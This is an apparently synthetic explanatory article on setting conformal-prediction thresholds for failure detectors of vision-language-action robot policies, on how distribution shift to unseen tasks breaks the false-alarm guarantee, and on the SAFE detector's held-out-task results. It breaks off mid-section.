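# Transferring calibrated failure detectors for generalist robot policies to unseen tasks and environments

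## Robot policies, failure scores and thresholds set by conformal prediction

A generalist robot policy is a single neural network that controls a robot across many tasks. The most capable are currently vision-language-action (VLA) policies. A VLA policy takes in camera images, the state of the robot's joints and a written instruction such as "close the drawer", and outputs motion commands. Engineers train it to imitate demonstrations by human operators, covering as wide a range of tasks as they can collect.

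VLA policies still fail often. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for them, reports success rates of up to 80 to 90% on training tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. According to Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, changes in an object's shape or position, different lighting and rephrased instructions can all trigger failures.

A failure detector is a program, usually far smaller than the policy, that computes a running score during each attempt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, or a person can take over. Developers usually set the threshold by recording successful attempts at tasks the robot already knows and choosing a value that few of their scores reached. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for turning past scores into a cutoff, puts a stated limit on the false alarm rate,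 provided that new attempts resemble the recorded ones. This condition can fail on tasks with no recorded attempts.

### A marker, a cup and a score

In one of the real-robot tasks in the SAFE experiments, a Franka Emika Panda arm has 400 time steps to follow the instruction "pick up the marker and place it in the cup". A rollout is one attempt, from the start until success or the time limit.

During a rollout, the policy plans actions in short sequences called action chunks. *FailureSpot* (2026), another paper on failure detection, reports that π0, a widely used VLA policy, plans 50 steps per chunk and the robot carries out the first 5 before the policy plans again. A 400-step rollout therefore contains 80 plans. OpenVLA, an older policy, plans one step at a time.

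A robot moving a marker to a cup may close its gripper beside the marker and carry nothing to the cup, drop the marker halfway, or freeze. Even a single policy can fail in several ways on a single task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm has to put a square nut on a peg. Across rollouts, it drops the nut early, drops it late, leaves it tilted on the peg, or never picks it up.

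The failure score is computed at each planning step and is higher when failure looks more likely. Methods compute it in different ways. Xu and colleagues measure how unusual the current observations are compared with those in successful demonstrations. SAFE trains a small network on the policy's internal activations, using rollouts with known outcomes. Agia's method measures how much two consecutive chunks differ on the steps they both cover. The rule for setting the threshold is the same in every case because it uses only the scores.

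### What counts as a false alarm

If the marker ends up in the cup but the detector raised an alarm at any point on the way, that rollout counts as one false alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with at least one alarm. Agia counts false alarms the same way.

Counting false alarms by rollout is much stricter than counting them by step. Suppose each of the 80 scores in a successful rollout independently had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold. The chance of at least one crossing would be $1 - 0.99^{80}$, about 55%. Real scores are correlated across steps, so the true figure would be lower, but a per-step error rate is still a poor guide to how often the robot stops unnecessarily.

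Counting by rollout also simplifies the bookkeeping. With a constant threshold, an alarm sounds during a rollout if and only if the rollout's highest score, its peak score, exceeds the threshold, so the peak score can replace all eighty scores.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm, which can mislead someone reading the alarm log. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at a task, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 60% of failures will raise, on average, 4.5 false alarms and 6 true ones. Over 40% of its alarms are then false, even though it meets its 5% target.

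### Setting the threshold by ranks

The user first picks a target rate $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate the calibration should respect. The simplest calibration then goes like this:

1. Record $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector. These are the calibration rollouts.
2. Take the peak score of each and sort them, $M_{(1)} \le M_{(2)} \le \dots \le M_{(n)}$.
3. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number.
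4. Use $M_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest peak, as the threshold. If $k$ exceeds $n$ there is no such peak, the threshold is infinite, and the alarm never sounds.

With 19 rollouts and a target of 5%, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. With 18 rollouts, $k = \lceil 18.05 \rceil = 19$, which is more than the number of rollouts, so there is no finite threshold. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 successes, and a 1% target needs at least 99. At the 5% target, the threshold stays at the largest peak up to 38 rollouts and moves to the second largest at 39.

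When the calibration set is small, one clumsy success, such as a rollout in which the arm fumbled a marker before getting it right, can set the threshold alone. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that in real-robot tests with 20 calibration rollouts at the 5% level, a single outlier can raise the threshold so far that some detectors miss many of the failures on some tasks.

The $n+1$ in step 3 matters a lot with only 20 peaks. Their plain 95% quantile is roughly the 19th smallest, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule gives 1 in 21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile and rightly treats the resulting level as approximate.

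Step 1 also needs successful rollouts that the detector was not trained on. Training lowers the detector's scores on the successes it learns from, so a threshold set on those same rollouts will be too low and will flag too many new successes as failures. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) therefore sets aside the calibration successes before training.

### Why the rule works

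The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable when every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. For example, suppose the laboratory's light varies from day to day and shifts the scores. If the calibration rollouts and the new rollout all come from one randomly chosen day, their peaks share that day's shift. The peaks are therefore dependent, but reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If the calibration rollouts are instead recorded on Monday and the new one on Friday, the new peak does not share the others' shift, so the peaks are not exchangeable.

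Now take the $n$ calibration peaks together with the peak of one new successful rollout, $n+1$ numbers in all, and assume there are no ties. If they are exchangeable, the new peak is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It triggers an alarm only when it lies above $M_{(k)}$, which means that it ranks among the top $n+1-k$ of the $n+1$ numbers. So

$$P(\text{alarm on a new success}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

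because $k \ge (n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ties can only make alarms rarer, and when $k > n$ there are none. With 19 rollouts the new peak triggers an alarm only if it is the largest of 20, which has probability 1/20. Rounding up costs little: without ties, the alarm probability falls short of $\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$.

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the score, so the guarantee holds even for a detector that is badly trained or outputs random numbers. This generality makes the method attractive, but it also means that the guarantee covers only successes and does not bound the number of failures the detector misses.

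### The guarantee is an average over calibration sets

The probability above averages over random draws of both the new rollout and the calibration set. In practice, an engineer collects one calibration set and fixes one threshold. The false-alarm rate of that threshold over all future successful rollouts, called the realised rate, depends on which rollouts are in the calibration set.

With 19 calibration rollouts, the threshold is the largest peak score. The realised false-alarm rate exceeds 10% when all 19 peaks fall below the 90th percentile of all successful peaks, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate exceeds 5% in 38% of calibration sets ($0.95^{19}$) and exceeds 20% in 1.4% of them. The median rate is about 3.6%, below the 5% target, but a few sets with high rates raise the average to 5%.

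The general law comes from replacing each peak by its percentile among all successful peaks. If the peaks are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers follows the distribution $\text{Beta}(k, n+1-k)$. The false-alarm rate is one minus that percentile, so it follows $\text{Beta}(n+1-k, k)$. Its variance is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so the spread shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. At a 5% target:

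| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | Average rate | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest peak | 5% | 13.5% |
| 39 | 2nd largest | 5% | 8.8% |
| 59 | 3rd largest | 5% | 5.7% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 5% | 2.5% |

The problem is no smaller at looser targets. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) find that with 30 calibration points and a 10% target error, the realised error has about a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%.

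To guarantee more than an average rate, Angelopoulos and colleagues run the same procedure at a stricter level, chosen so that the realised false-alarm rate stays under $\alpha$ with a stated confidence. If the threshold is the largest peak score among $n$ successful rollouts, the realised rate exceeds 5% with probability $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So 59 successful rollouts give 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5%. The average false-alarm rate is then 1 in 60, but the higher threshold catches fewer failures.

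The beta law also requires a stronger assumption than the rank proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is enough for statements about the average rate, but statements about the realised rate require independent draws from a single distribution.

### A threshold that changes during the rollout

A constant threshold doesn't account for how scores normally change during a task. Many scores may rise while the gripper closes on the marker and settle once it holds. Others can only grow, as in one version of SAFE, which adds up its outputs over time. For these, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at the last step is far too high at the first.

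FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, brought a time-varying threshold into robot failure detection, taking over a statistical construction for whole curves, functional conformal prediction. The threshold at step $t$ is a mean curve plus a width. The engineer splits the calibration rollouts into two halves. From the first half come the average score at each step, $\mu_t$, and a measure of how far successful rollouts typically stray from it at that step, $s_t$. Each rollout in the second half then yields a single number, the largest excess over the mean in units of that spread:

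$$D_j = \max_t \frac{\text{score}_j(t) - \mu_t}{s_t}.$$

(An upper threshold needs the excess above the mean, but the paper's appendix reverses the subtraction, which would measure dips below it.) A high quantile of these numbers, $h$, sets the width, and the threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,s_t$.

A new success triggers an alarm only if its own $D$ exceeds $h$. The rank argument therefore applies to $D$ just as it did to the peak score, and the beta law holds with $n$ equal to the size of the second half. The finite-sample bound still requires $h$ to be the corrected $k$-th smallest value. With an even split, a 5% target now requires at least 38 successful rollouts for a finite threshold.

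Several later detectors for VLA policies, including SAFE and FailureSpot, use this functional band. It assumes that step 100 falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every rollout, which is false when one success takes twice as long as another. VLA-FAIL keeps a constant threshold because its tasks include a drawer task whose episodes vary in length. Computing time is no reason to prefer either, since *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports 0.1 milliseconds for the version built on maximum scores and 0.7 milliseconds for the functional one.

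### Ranking failures and hitting the target rate

Papers in this field often give more prominence to whether the score ranks failures above successes than to whether the threshold achieves the rate the user asked for, which is a separate question.

The standard measure of ranking is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. SAFE computes ROC-AUC from each rollout's peak score, which suits an alarm that can sound at any step.

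Suppose the calibration peaks for the marker task run from 0.2 to 0.5, and the threshold is 0.5. On a new task, successes peak between 0.6 and 0.8 and failures between 0.9 and 1.0. The ROC-AUC on the new task is 100% because every failure peaks above every success, but the false-alarm rate is also 100% because every success peaks above the threshold. The random-number detector, calibrated by ranks, raises false alarms on 5% of successes, which is the target rate, but it also catches only 5% of failures and has a ROC-AUC of 50%.

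VLA-FAIL puts its thresholded results in an appendix because, it argues, the choice of threshold confounds comparisons between methods. That is fair for comparing scores, but an operator who will run a detector at one particular threshold most needs to know how well it works at that threshold. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results both with and without thresholds. It applies the thresholds from the familiar tasks unchanged to altered versions of those tasks, and it limits the conformal guarantee to successful rollouts under the original conditions.

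Its thresholded measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. This measure is common, but it can hide the false-alarm rate. A detector that catches 55% of failures with 5% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 75%, and so does one that catches every failure but flags half of all successes.

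## Why a threshold set on known tasks loses its guarantee on a new one

The rank argument holds only if successes on the new task have the same distribution of peak scores as the calibration successes. Suppose successful peaks on known tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With enough calibration rollouts, a 10% false-alarm target puts the threshold at about 1.28. If successful peaks on a new task average 1 instead of 0, the threshold is only 0.28 above their mean, and 39% of the successes raise a false alarm.

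If successes on the new task peak 1 lower, only 1% raise an alarm, but whatever lowered their scores has probably lowered the scores of failures too. If failures on known tasks peak around 3, with the same spread, the detector catches 96% of them. If they also drop by 1 on the new task, it catches 76%. The ROC-AUC is 98% in both cases.

The same upward shift of 1 causes a proportionally larger increase in false alarms when the target is stricter. It raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 26% for a 5% target, and from 1% to 9% for a 1% target. False alarms can also increase when the average score stays the same. If the new successes have the old mean but twice the spread, 26% of them cross the threshold set for a 10% target.

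### A bound on the extra false alarms

$P$ is the distribution of successful peaks on known tasks, and $Q$ is the distribution of successful peaks on the new task. The total variation distance $d_{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under $P$ and $Q$. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

A false alarm is one such event, a successful rollout with a peak above the threshold $t$. So for any fixed $t$,

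$$Q(\text{peak} > t) \le P(\text{peak} > t) + d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The threshold depends on the calibration rollouts, but not on the new one. Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at most $\alpha$, by the rank argument. Hence

$$\text{average false-alarm rate on the new task} \le \alpha + d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The same argument covers a time-varying threshold, with $D$, the largest standardised excess over the mean curve, in place of the peak.

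For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the old with mean 0 and the new with mean 1, the event whose probability differs most between them is "peak above 0.5", halfway between the means. Its probability is 31% under the old distribution and 69% under the new one, so the distance is 38 percentage points and the bound is 48%. The true rate is lower, 39%, because the threshold is 1.28 rather than 0.5.

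| Shift of successful peaks | True false-alarm rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 48% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| +0.5 | 22% | 30% |
| +1 | 39% | 48% |
| +2 | 76% | 78% |

The first row shows the bound's main weakness, which is that it has no direction.

The total variation bound can also be much too pessimistic because it counts differences that don't affect the false-alarm rate. Suppose peaks on known tasks take the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and so on, and peaks on the new task take 0.11, 0.13, 0.15 and so on. The distributions share no value, so their total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless, although the two false-alarm rates could be almost equal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance avoids this by comparing only the probabilities of falling below each possible cutoff, which are all that alarms depend on. It is never larger than total variation. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in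 *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove bounds with distances of this kind for cutoffs based on ranks. In the shifted-normal example the two distances are equal, so using Kolmogorov–Smirnov does not tighten the bound.

Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable, since they would be useful only if the distance shrank towards zero. Recording more rollouts of the old tasks doesn't shrink it. An engineer with 10,000 calibration rollouts knows the old 90th percentile very precisely but is still 29 points over target after a shift of 1.

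### The general result

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the "coverage gap" that makes no assumption about how the rollouts relate to one another. For the prediction intervals the paper studies, this gap is how far the share of new values inside the interval falls below its target. For a failure detector, it is how far the false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$.

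Take the list of all $n+1$ peaks, $R$, and let $R^i$ be the same list with the new peak and the $i$-th calibration peak swapped. If the rollouts are exchangeable, the swap changes nothing in distribution. Otherwise, for the ordinary unweighted threshold,

$$\text{coverage gap} \le \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(R, R^i).$$

When the rollouts are independent, each term is at most $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the $i$-th calibration peak's distribution and the new one's. The factor of 2 comes from the swap changing two positions in the list. In the shifted-normal example this gives up to 62 extra points and a bound of about 72%, looser than the 48% from the direct argument. However, the swap argument also allows the calibration rollouts to all come from different distributions and to depend on one another.

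The distances in their result are between detector scores, not camera images. Images from a new kitchen and from the laboratory may have a total variation distance of 1, and the gap can still be small if the score doesn't depend on the background. A threshold can therefore transfer to a scene the robot has never seen, but only if the scores have a similar distribution there.

One of the paper's experiments resembles the case of a new task. Barber and colleagues predicted how each US county's Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to make predictions for 1,957 counties elsewhere. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 10% target missed 26% of the time. In a second experiment, on Australian electricity data, the miss rate was 15% in the original time order. Randomly shuffling the same data, which makes them exchangeable, reduced it to 10%.

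### Why nobody can know the distance in advance

Estimating the distance requires peak scores from successful rollouts of the new task, which are missing. Photographs of the new scene or the text of the new instruction show that something has changed, but not what scores successful rollouts will get. Rollouts without recorded outcomes help little more, because high peak scores could come from successes whose scores have shifted or from a policy that mostly fails.

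No other way of using the old data avoids the problem. For any finite threshold, there could be a task on which every successful rollout peaks above it, and the old rollouts are equally consistent with that task and with one where the threshold works. Barber and colleagues likewise note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new data do not resemble the old. They add that nobody can tell beforehand in which direction coverage will miss its target. In their method, giving every old data point a weight of zero removes the coverage gap, but the interval then contains every possible value, so a robot's failure alarm would never sound.

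### What moves the scores

Several papers on robot failure detection state this limit. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not automatically carry over when the deployment distribution changes, and *SAFE* attributes its missed targets on some unseen-task benchmarks to a mismatch between score distributions. This mismatch can have different causes.

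**Unfamiliar objects and wording.** A policy that knows "pick up the marker and place it in the bowl" may receive "take the marker near the cup and place it in the bowl", with an extra object beside the cup. The correct motion is nearly the same, but the policy's internal activations are not. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conditions like this one and argues that clutter, lighting, new objects and rephrased instructions can change the scores enough to make the old threshold unreliable. A detector that measures how unusual the observations are, such as that of Xu and colleagues, will probably give higher scores, since a new object is unusual whether or not the robot handles it well. A small network trained to tell failures from successes may score too high or too low, because the new activations lie in a region where it had no examples. *SAFECAST* describes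 late and missed warnings as one result of such changes.

A cumulative failure score can grow with task length even when the policy is succeeding. In the real-robot experiments of *SAFE*, the robot has 200 steps to close a drawer and 500 to unfold a cloth, which is 40 and 100 plans if the policy replans every 5 steps. Suppose each plan of a successful rollout adds 0.1 to the score. The drawer rollout then ends at 4 and the cloth rollout at 10, so a constant threshold of 5 passes every successful drawer rollout and flags every successful cloth rollout, even though the score per plan is the same.

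Scores that don't accumulate are also affected, because each additional plan is another chance to cross. If the plans were independent and 40 of them gave a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 would give 12%. Agia accordingly states the guarantee only for new successes that are no longer than the calibrated length. (Robots that run at different control rates have the same problem even on a single task.)

Some successful behaviour resembles failure. In *SAFE*, annotators had to judge when a robot that froze or kept missing its grasp had failed, and they usually waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking it. *SAFE* also reports that successful rollouts could contain subtle signs of failure. A detector trained on drawers, where two missed grasps are a good reason for an alarm, will also flag them on a crumpled cloth, where they may be a normal part of succeeding.

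A slow but successful rollout also becomes misaligned with a time-varying threshold, which is why *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant one. This removes the timing error, but hesitation still produces high scores.

The policy may change even when the task and scene stay the same. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) requires by definition that the calibration rollouts and the new rollout come from one policy. Detectors that read the policy's activations are especially vulnerable to such a change, because training alters what those activations encode. *SAFE* used two checkpoints with the same architecture for two simulated robots, but because the checkpoints were trained separately, their feature spaces differed and each needed its own detector. A score that compares consecutive action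 chunks does not use the activations, but it will still shift if the new policy moves the robot differently.

Policy updates are routine in practice. When Rajaprakash and colleagues first ran the released π0 checkpoint on their robot, it never succeeded, so they fine-tuned it on 20 human demonstrations. Without any successful runs, they could not have set a threshold for the original checkpoint. Even with some successes, a threshold set for the original would not have applied to the fine-tuned checkpoint.

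*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) says that conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment because hardware wears, sensors drift, the environment changes and operators change how they behave. It recommends refitting the threshold over time. The bound of Barber and colleagues gives a usable recipe only for gradual change. If the distance between an old rollout's distribution and today's grows by at most $\epsilon$ for each rollout in between, and each rollout gets $\rho$ times the weight of the one after it, coverage falls short of its target by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.96$, this is 5 percentage points. However, at this $\rho$ even an endless record of rollouts has a total weight of only 24, barely more than the 19 successes that a 5% target needs.

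A change in the mix of tasks can raise the false-alarm rate even when the rate for each task stays the same. Suppose 80% of the calibration successes are drawer tasks, of which 2.5% cross the threshold, and 20% are cloth tasks, of which 40% do. The overall false-alarm rate is 10%, as intended. If the robot then moves to a laundry where the proportions are reversed, the rate rises to 32.5%.

### Covariate shift and other shifts

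The laundry example is a covariate shift, in which how often each situation occurs changes but the distribution of peak scores among successes in each situation stays the same. A situation here is everything given at the start of a rollout, such as the instruction, the objects and their layout. Whether a shift is of this kind determines whether the old rollouts still contain the information needed to set the threshold for the new task.

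| Change | How often situations occur | Scores in the same situation | Can the old rollouts repair the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cloths, fewer drawers | changes | same | yes, after reweighting |
| New object, wording or longer task | new situations appear | no old record | no |
| Updated policy | same | change | no |
| Slower arm speed on the same tasks | same | change | no |
| Gradual wear | same | change slowly | partly, from recent rollouts |

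Under covariate shift, an engineer can weight each old rollout by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more or less common its situation has become. Barber and colleagues stress that this requires knowing the ratios or approximating them well.

A new object can be treated as covariate shift, in which an object that was very rare in calibration becomes common, but a situation that never occurred in calibration has no rollouts to reweight. Whether a new mug counts as a new situation or as another instance of "a cup-like object on a table" depends on how the detector responds to mugs, which is unknown until scores are recorded for them. Reweighting cannot help with an updated policy. The scenes are the same as before, so all the weights are equal and the threshold does not change.

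### The success rate and the meaning of an alarm

VLA policies succeed much less often on new tasks, but that alone does not explain the extra false alarms, because the false-alarm rate counts only successes. If a policy fails more often but its successes score as before, the rate stays the same. Barber and colleagues mention this kind of change, called label shift, in which each outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same as before. Label shift does not affect the false-alarm rate of a threshold set on successes alone.

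A drop in success that is uneven across situations does affect the false-alarm rate indirectly, because it changes the mix of successful tasks. Suppose a robot attempts drawers and cloths equally often and succeeds at 90% of both. With the rates above, 21% of its successes raise alarms. If its success on cloths falls to 30%, cloth tasks make up a smaller share of its successes, and the false-alarm rate drops to 12% even though the robot has become worse.

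What the success rate always changes is how much to believe an alarm. If $s$ is the success rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $c$ the share of failures caught, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{c(1-s)}{c(1-s) + f s}.$$

If a detector raises an alarm on $f = 10\%$ of successful rollouts and $c = 70\%$ of failed ones, 100 rollouts on known tasks with 85% success produce an average of 8.5 false alarms and 10.5 true ones, so 55% of alarms are justified. On a new task with 45% success and the same two rates, there are 4.5 false alarms and 38.5 true ones, so 90% are justified. However, the chance that a rollout without an alarm succeeds falls from 94% to 71%.

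If the false-alarm rate on the new task rises to 39%, as in the shifted-normal example, and $c$ stays at 70%, 100 rollouts produce about 17.5 false alarms and 38.5 true ones. So 69% of alarms are correct, which is still more than on the known tasks. An operator who judges the detector by this percentage would conclude that it works better on the new task, even though it interrupts nearly four times as many successes as the target allows.

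## The first multitask detector on held-out tasks: SAFE

Nobody can tell how far a detector's scores will shift on a new task without recording rollouts of it. Researchers therefore build the detector on some tasks and test it on held-out ones. In *SAFE* (NeurIPS 2025), a team from the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute reported what it believes was the first such test for VLA policies.

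Most earlier detectors covered a single task, and each needed its own rollouts, training and threshold. A VLA policy may receive an instruction that nobody has tried, so SAFE trained one detector on several tasks and applied it to others without new rollouts.

### From activations to a failure score

SAFE started from a plot of the activations of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as discrete tokens. The team ran the policy on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, and plotted its activations with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. t-SNE did not use the rollouts' outcomes, yet activations from failed rollouts of different tasks fell in the same region, which the team calls the "failure zone". In one rollout, the activations entered this zone only when the arm dropped a pot halfway through.

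This region may reflect one way of failing more than failure in general. According to the appendix of *SAFE*, π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO when its actions become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions outside the camera's view, which probably look similar in every task. OpenVLA mostly freezes or shakes in place, and its failures form many small clusters. On a real Franka arm, where failures were more varied, the plot shows no clear separation.

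SAFE takes the activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions. Each planning step yields many vectors, for example one per output token, and SAFE reduces them to a single vector $e_t$ by keeping the first, the last or both, or by averaging. A small network, which has two versions, then turns the sequence of vectors into a failure score.

SAFE-MLP scores each plan separately and adds up the results:

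$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} p_\tau, \qquad p_\tau = \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $g$ is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. After 80 plans the score lies somewhere between 0 and 80, and it can never fall. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one plan to the next. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can drop again if the robot recovers.

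For training, people only need to label each rollout as a success or a failure. They don't have to mark when things went wrong. Training pushes every $p_\tau$ towards 0 in successful rollouts and towards 1 in failed ones, including the steps before any mistake. For SAFE-MLP the loss adds up $s_t$ over all $T$ plans of a successful rollout, which is the same as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T-\tau+1)\,p_\tau .$$

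The first output therefore counts $T$ times and the last output once. In a rollout of 80 plans, the first half gets 75% of the weight. The same weights apply to failed rollouts, with $1-p_\tau$ in place of $p_\tau$.

So SAFE-MLP learns mostly from early steps, when the activations largely reflect the instruction and the starting scene. This may be why it flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step, before anything could have gone wrong. It could be predicting these failures from an awkward starting layout, which might also matter on a new task, or from having learned which training tasks the policy tends to fail, which would not help on a new one.

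SAFE's detector trains in less than a minute, and scoring adds less than a millisecond per plan, under 1% of the computing time of π0 or π0-FAST.

### The held-out tasks

The team tested SAFE in three environments:

- **LIBERO-10.** Three policies (OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0) each made 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks and succeeded 54%, 60% and 85% of the time. The team drew three tasks at random as unseen. Of the rollouts on the other seven, 60% went into training and 40% into calibration.
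- **SimplerEnv.** This simulator copies the real setups of two robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. For each robot, a public re-implementation of π0 made 100 attempts at each of four tasks, three seen and one unseen. The team left out a fifth Google Robot task, picking up a Coke can, because the policy succeeded 98% of the time.
- **A real Franka arm.** π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks until the team had 30 successes and 30 failures on each. Ten tasks were seen and three unseen.

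The team repeated each simulated experiment with three random splits of the tasks and the Franka experiment with five.

A task held out from the detector's training is not always new to the policy. The LIBERO policies were checkpoints that their developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO, so a task new to SAFE could be one the policy had trained on. This is an easier test than an instruction new to the policy, which could change its activations much more. The Franka policy had no extra training in the team's laboratory, so that experiment is closer to real use.

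### Ranking failures on new tasks

The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent, with the standard deviation across splits. The last column shows the rival method that did best on unseen tasks in that setting.

| Setting | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Best rival, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 ± 2.4 | 73.5 ± 5.4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.5 ± 5.6 | 69.5 ± 6.1 |
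| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 5.7 | 93.0 ± 2.6 | 84.5 ± 7.3 | 85.3 ± 6.7 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 ± 7.4 | 73.3 ± 11.9 | 77.0 ± 5.3 | 71.1 ± 6.9 | 75.2 ± 5.1 |
| π0 re-implementation, SimplerEnv | 89.5 ± 4.5 | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 88.9 ± 6.3 | 80.1 ± 10.5 | 74.7 ± 15.0 |
| Simulation average | 81.4 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 86.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 5.9 | 77.3 ± 5.8 | 58.7 ± 4.4 | 60.3 ± 4.8 |

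In simulation, SAFE-MLP scores only 3.4 points lower on average on unseen tasks than on seen ones. On the real Franka arm, its score drops 22.6 points, from 86.8% to 64.2%, which is closer to chance than to its score on seen tasks. Every Franka task had equal numbers of successes and failures, so the detector could not have reached 86.8% by learning which tasks were hard. It must have learned cues within each task, and most of those cues apparently did not transfer.

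No choice of threshold can make up for a loss like this. If successes and failures have normally distributed peak scores with equal spread, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, the detector catches 62% of failures at a ROC-AUC of 86.8% and 22% at 64.2%.

The best competing method on average trains no network. It stores the activations from the training rollouts and scores a new one by its distance to the nearest stored successes minus its distance to the nearest stored failures. With cosine distance, it averages 73.9% on unseen simulated tasks, 4.1 points below SAFE-MLP. Most of that gap comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP leads by 13.5 points. Across the three LIBERO settings, its lead averages less than one point. Much of the detection performance therefore seems to come from the policy's activations, and the evidence for training a network on them depends heavily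 on SimplerEnv, which has one unseen task per robot.

Among methods that don't use the activations, scores based on the probabilities that a policy assigns to its own output tokens averaged between 54% and 62% on unseen tasks. Measuring the disagreement among ten candidate actions per step worked better, but it slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by 2.2 on the team's hardware. Agia's comparison of consecutive action chunks, with ten samples, was the best method for π0-FAST on LIBERO at 85.3%, but it scored 47.9% for π0 on the same benchmark. A version with one sample per step reached 38.0% on the unseen Franka tasks, which is worse than guessing.

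The NeurIPS slides for *SAFE* include another real robot, a WidowX arm running OpenVLA. A third-party summary reports that *SAFE* has an ROC-AUC of 88.4% on unseen tasks. That number needs checking, because the summary attributes π0-FAST's LIBERO results to π0, and the paper's table lists 88.42% as a competing method's score on seen SimplerEnv tasks.

### Scores that measure novelty

Xu and colleagues had found that two out-of-distribution scores, RND and LogpZO, worked best for single-task policies. Both methods train a network on data from successful rollouts and give high scores to data unlike it, so successful rollouts of a new task may also score high.

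*SAFE* reports that RND and LogpZO both overfit to the training tasks. RND falls from 74.6% on seen simulated tasks to 66.0% on unseen ones, and LogpZO falls from 79.7% to 71.0%. On unseen tasks with the Franka arm, RND scores 45.8% and LogpZO 52.2%, both close to chance. The original methods work on observations and actions, but the team adapted them to use the policy's activations. For each method, they trained one network on successes and another on failures, and used the difference between the two as the score.

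Methods other than these two also overfit. On the Franka arm, SAFE-MLP's score drops more than either of theirs from seen to unseen tasks, and it stays ahead only because it starts much higher. Mahalanobis distance, a simple statistical measure, scores 88.4% on the seen SimplerEnv tasks and 52.8% on the unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

### False alarms on the unseen tasks

*SAFE* sets a time-varying threshold on successful calibration rollouts pooled from all seen tasks, then applies it unchanged to the unseen tasks. An appendix plots the true-negative rate (one minus the false-alarm rate) for a range of target rates $\alpha$. If the guarantee had carried over, the curves would lie at or slightly above $1-\alpha$.

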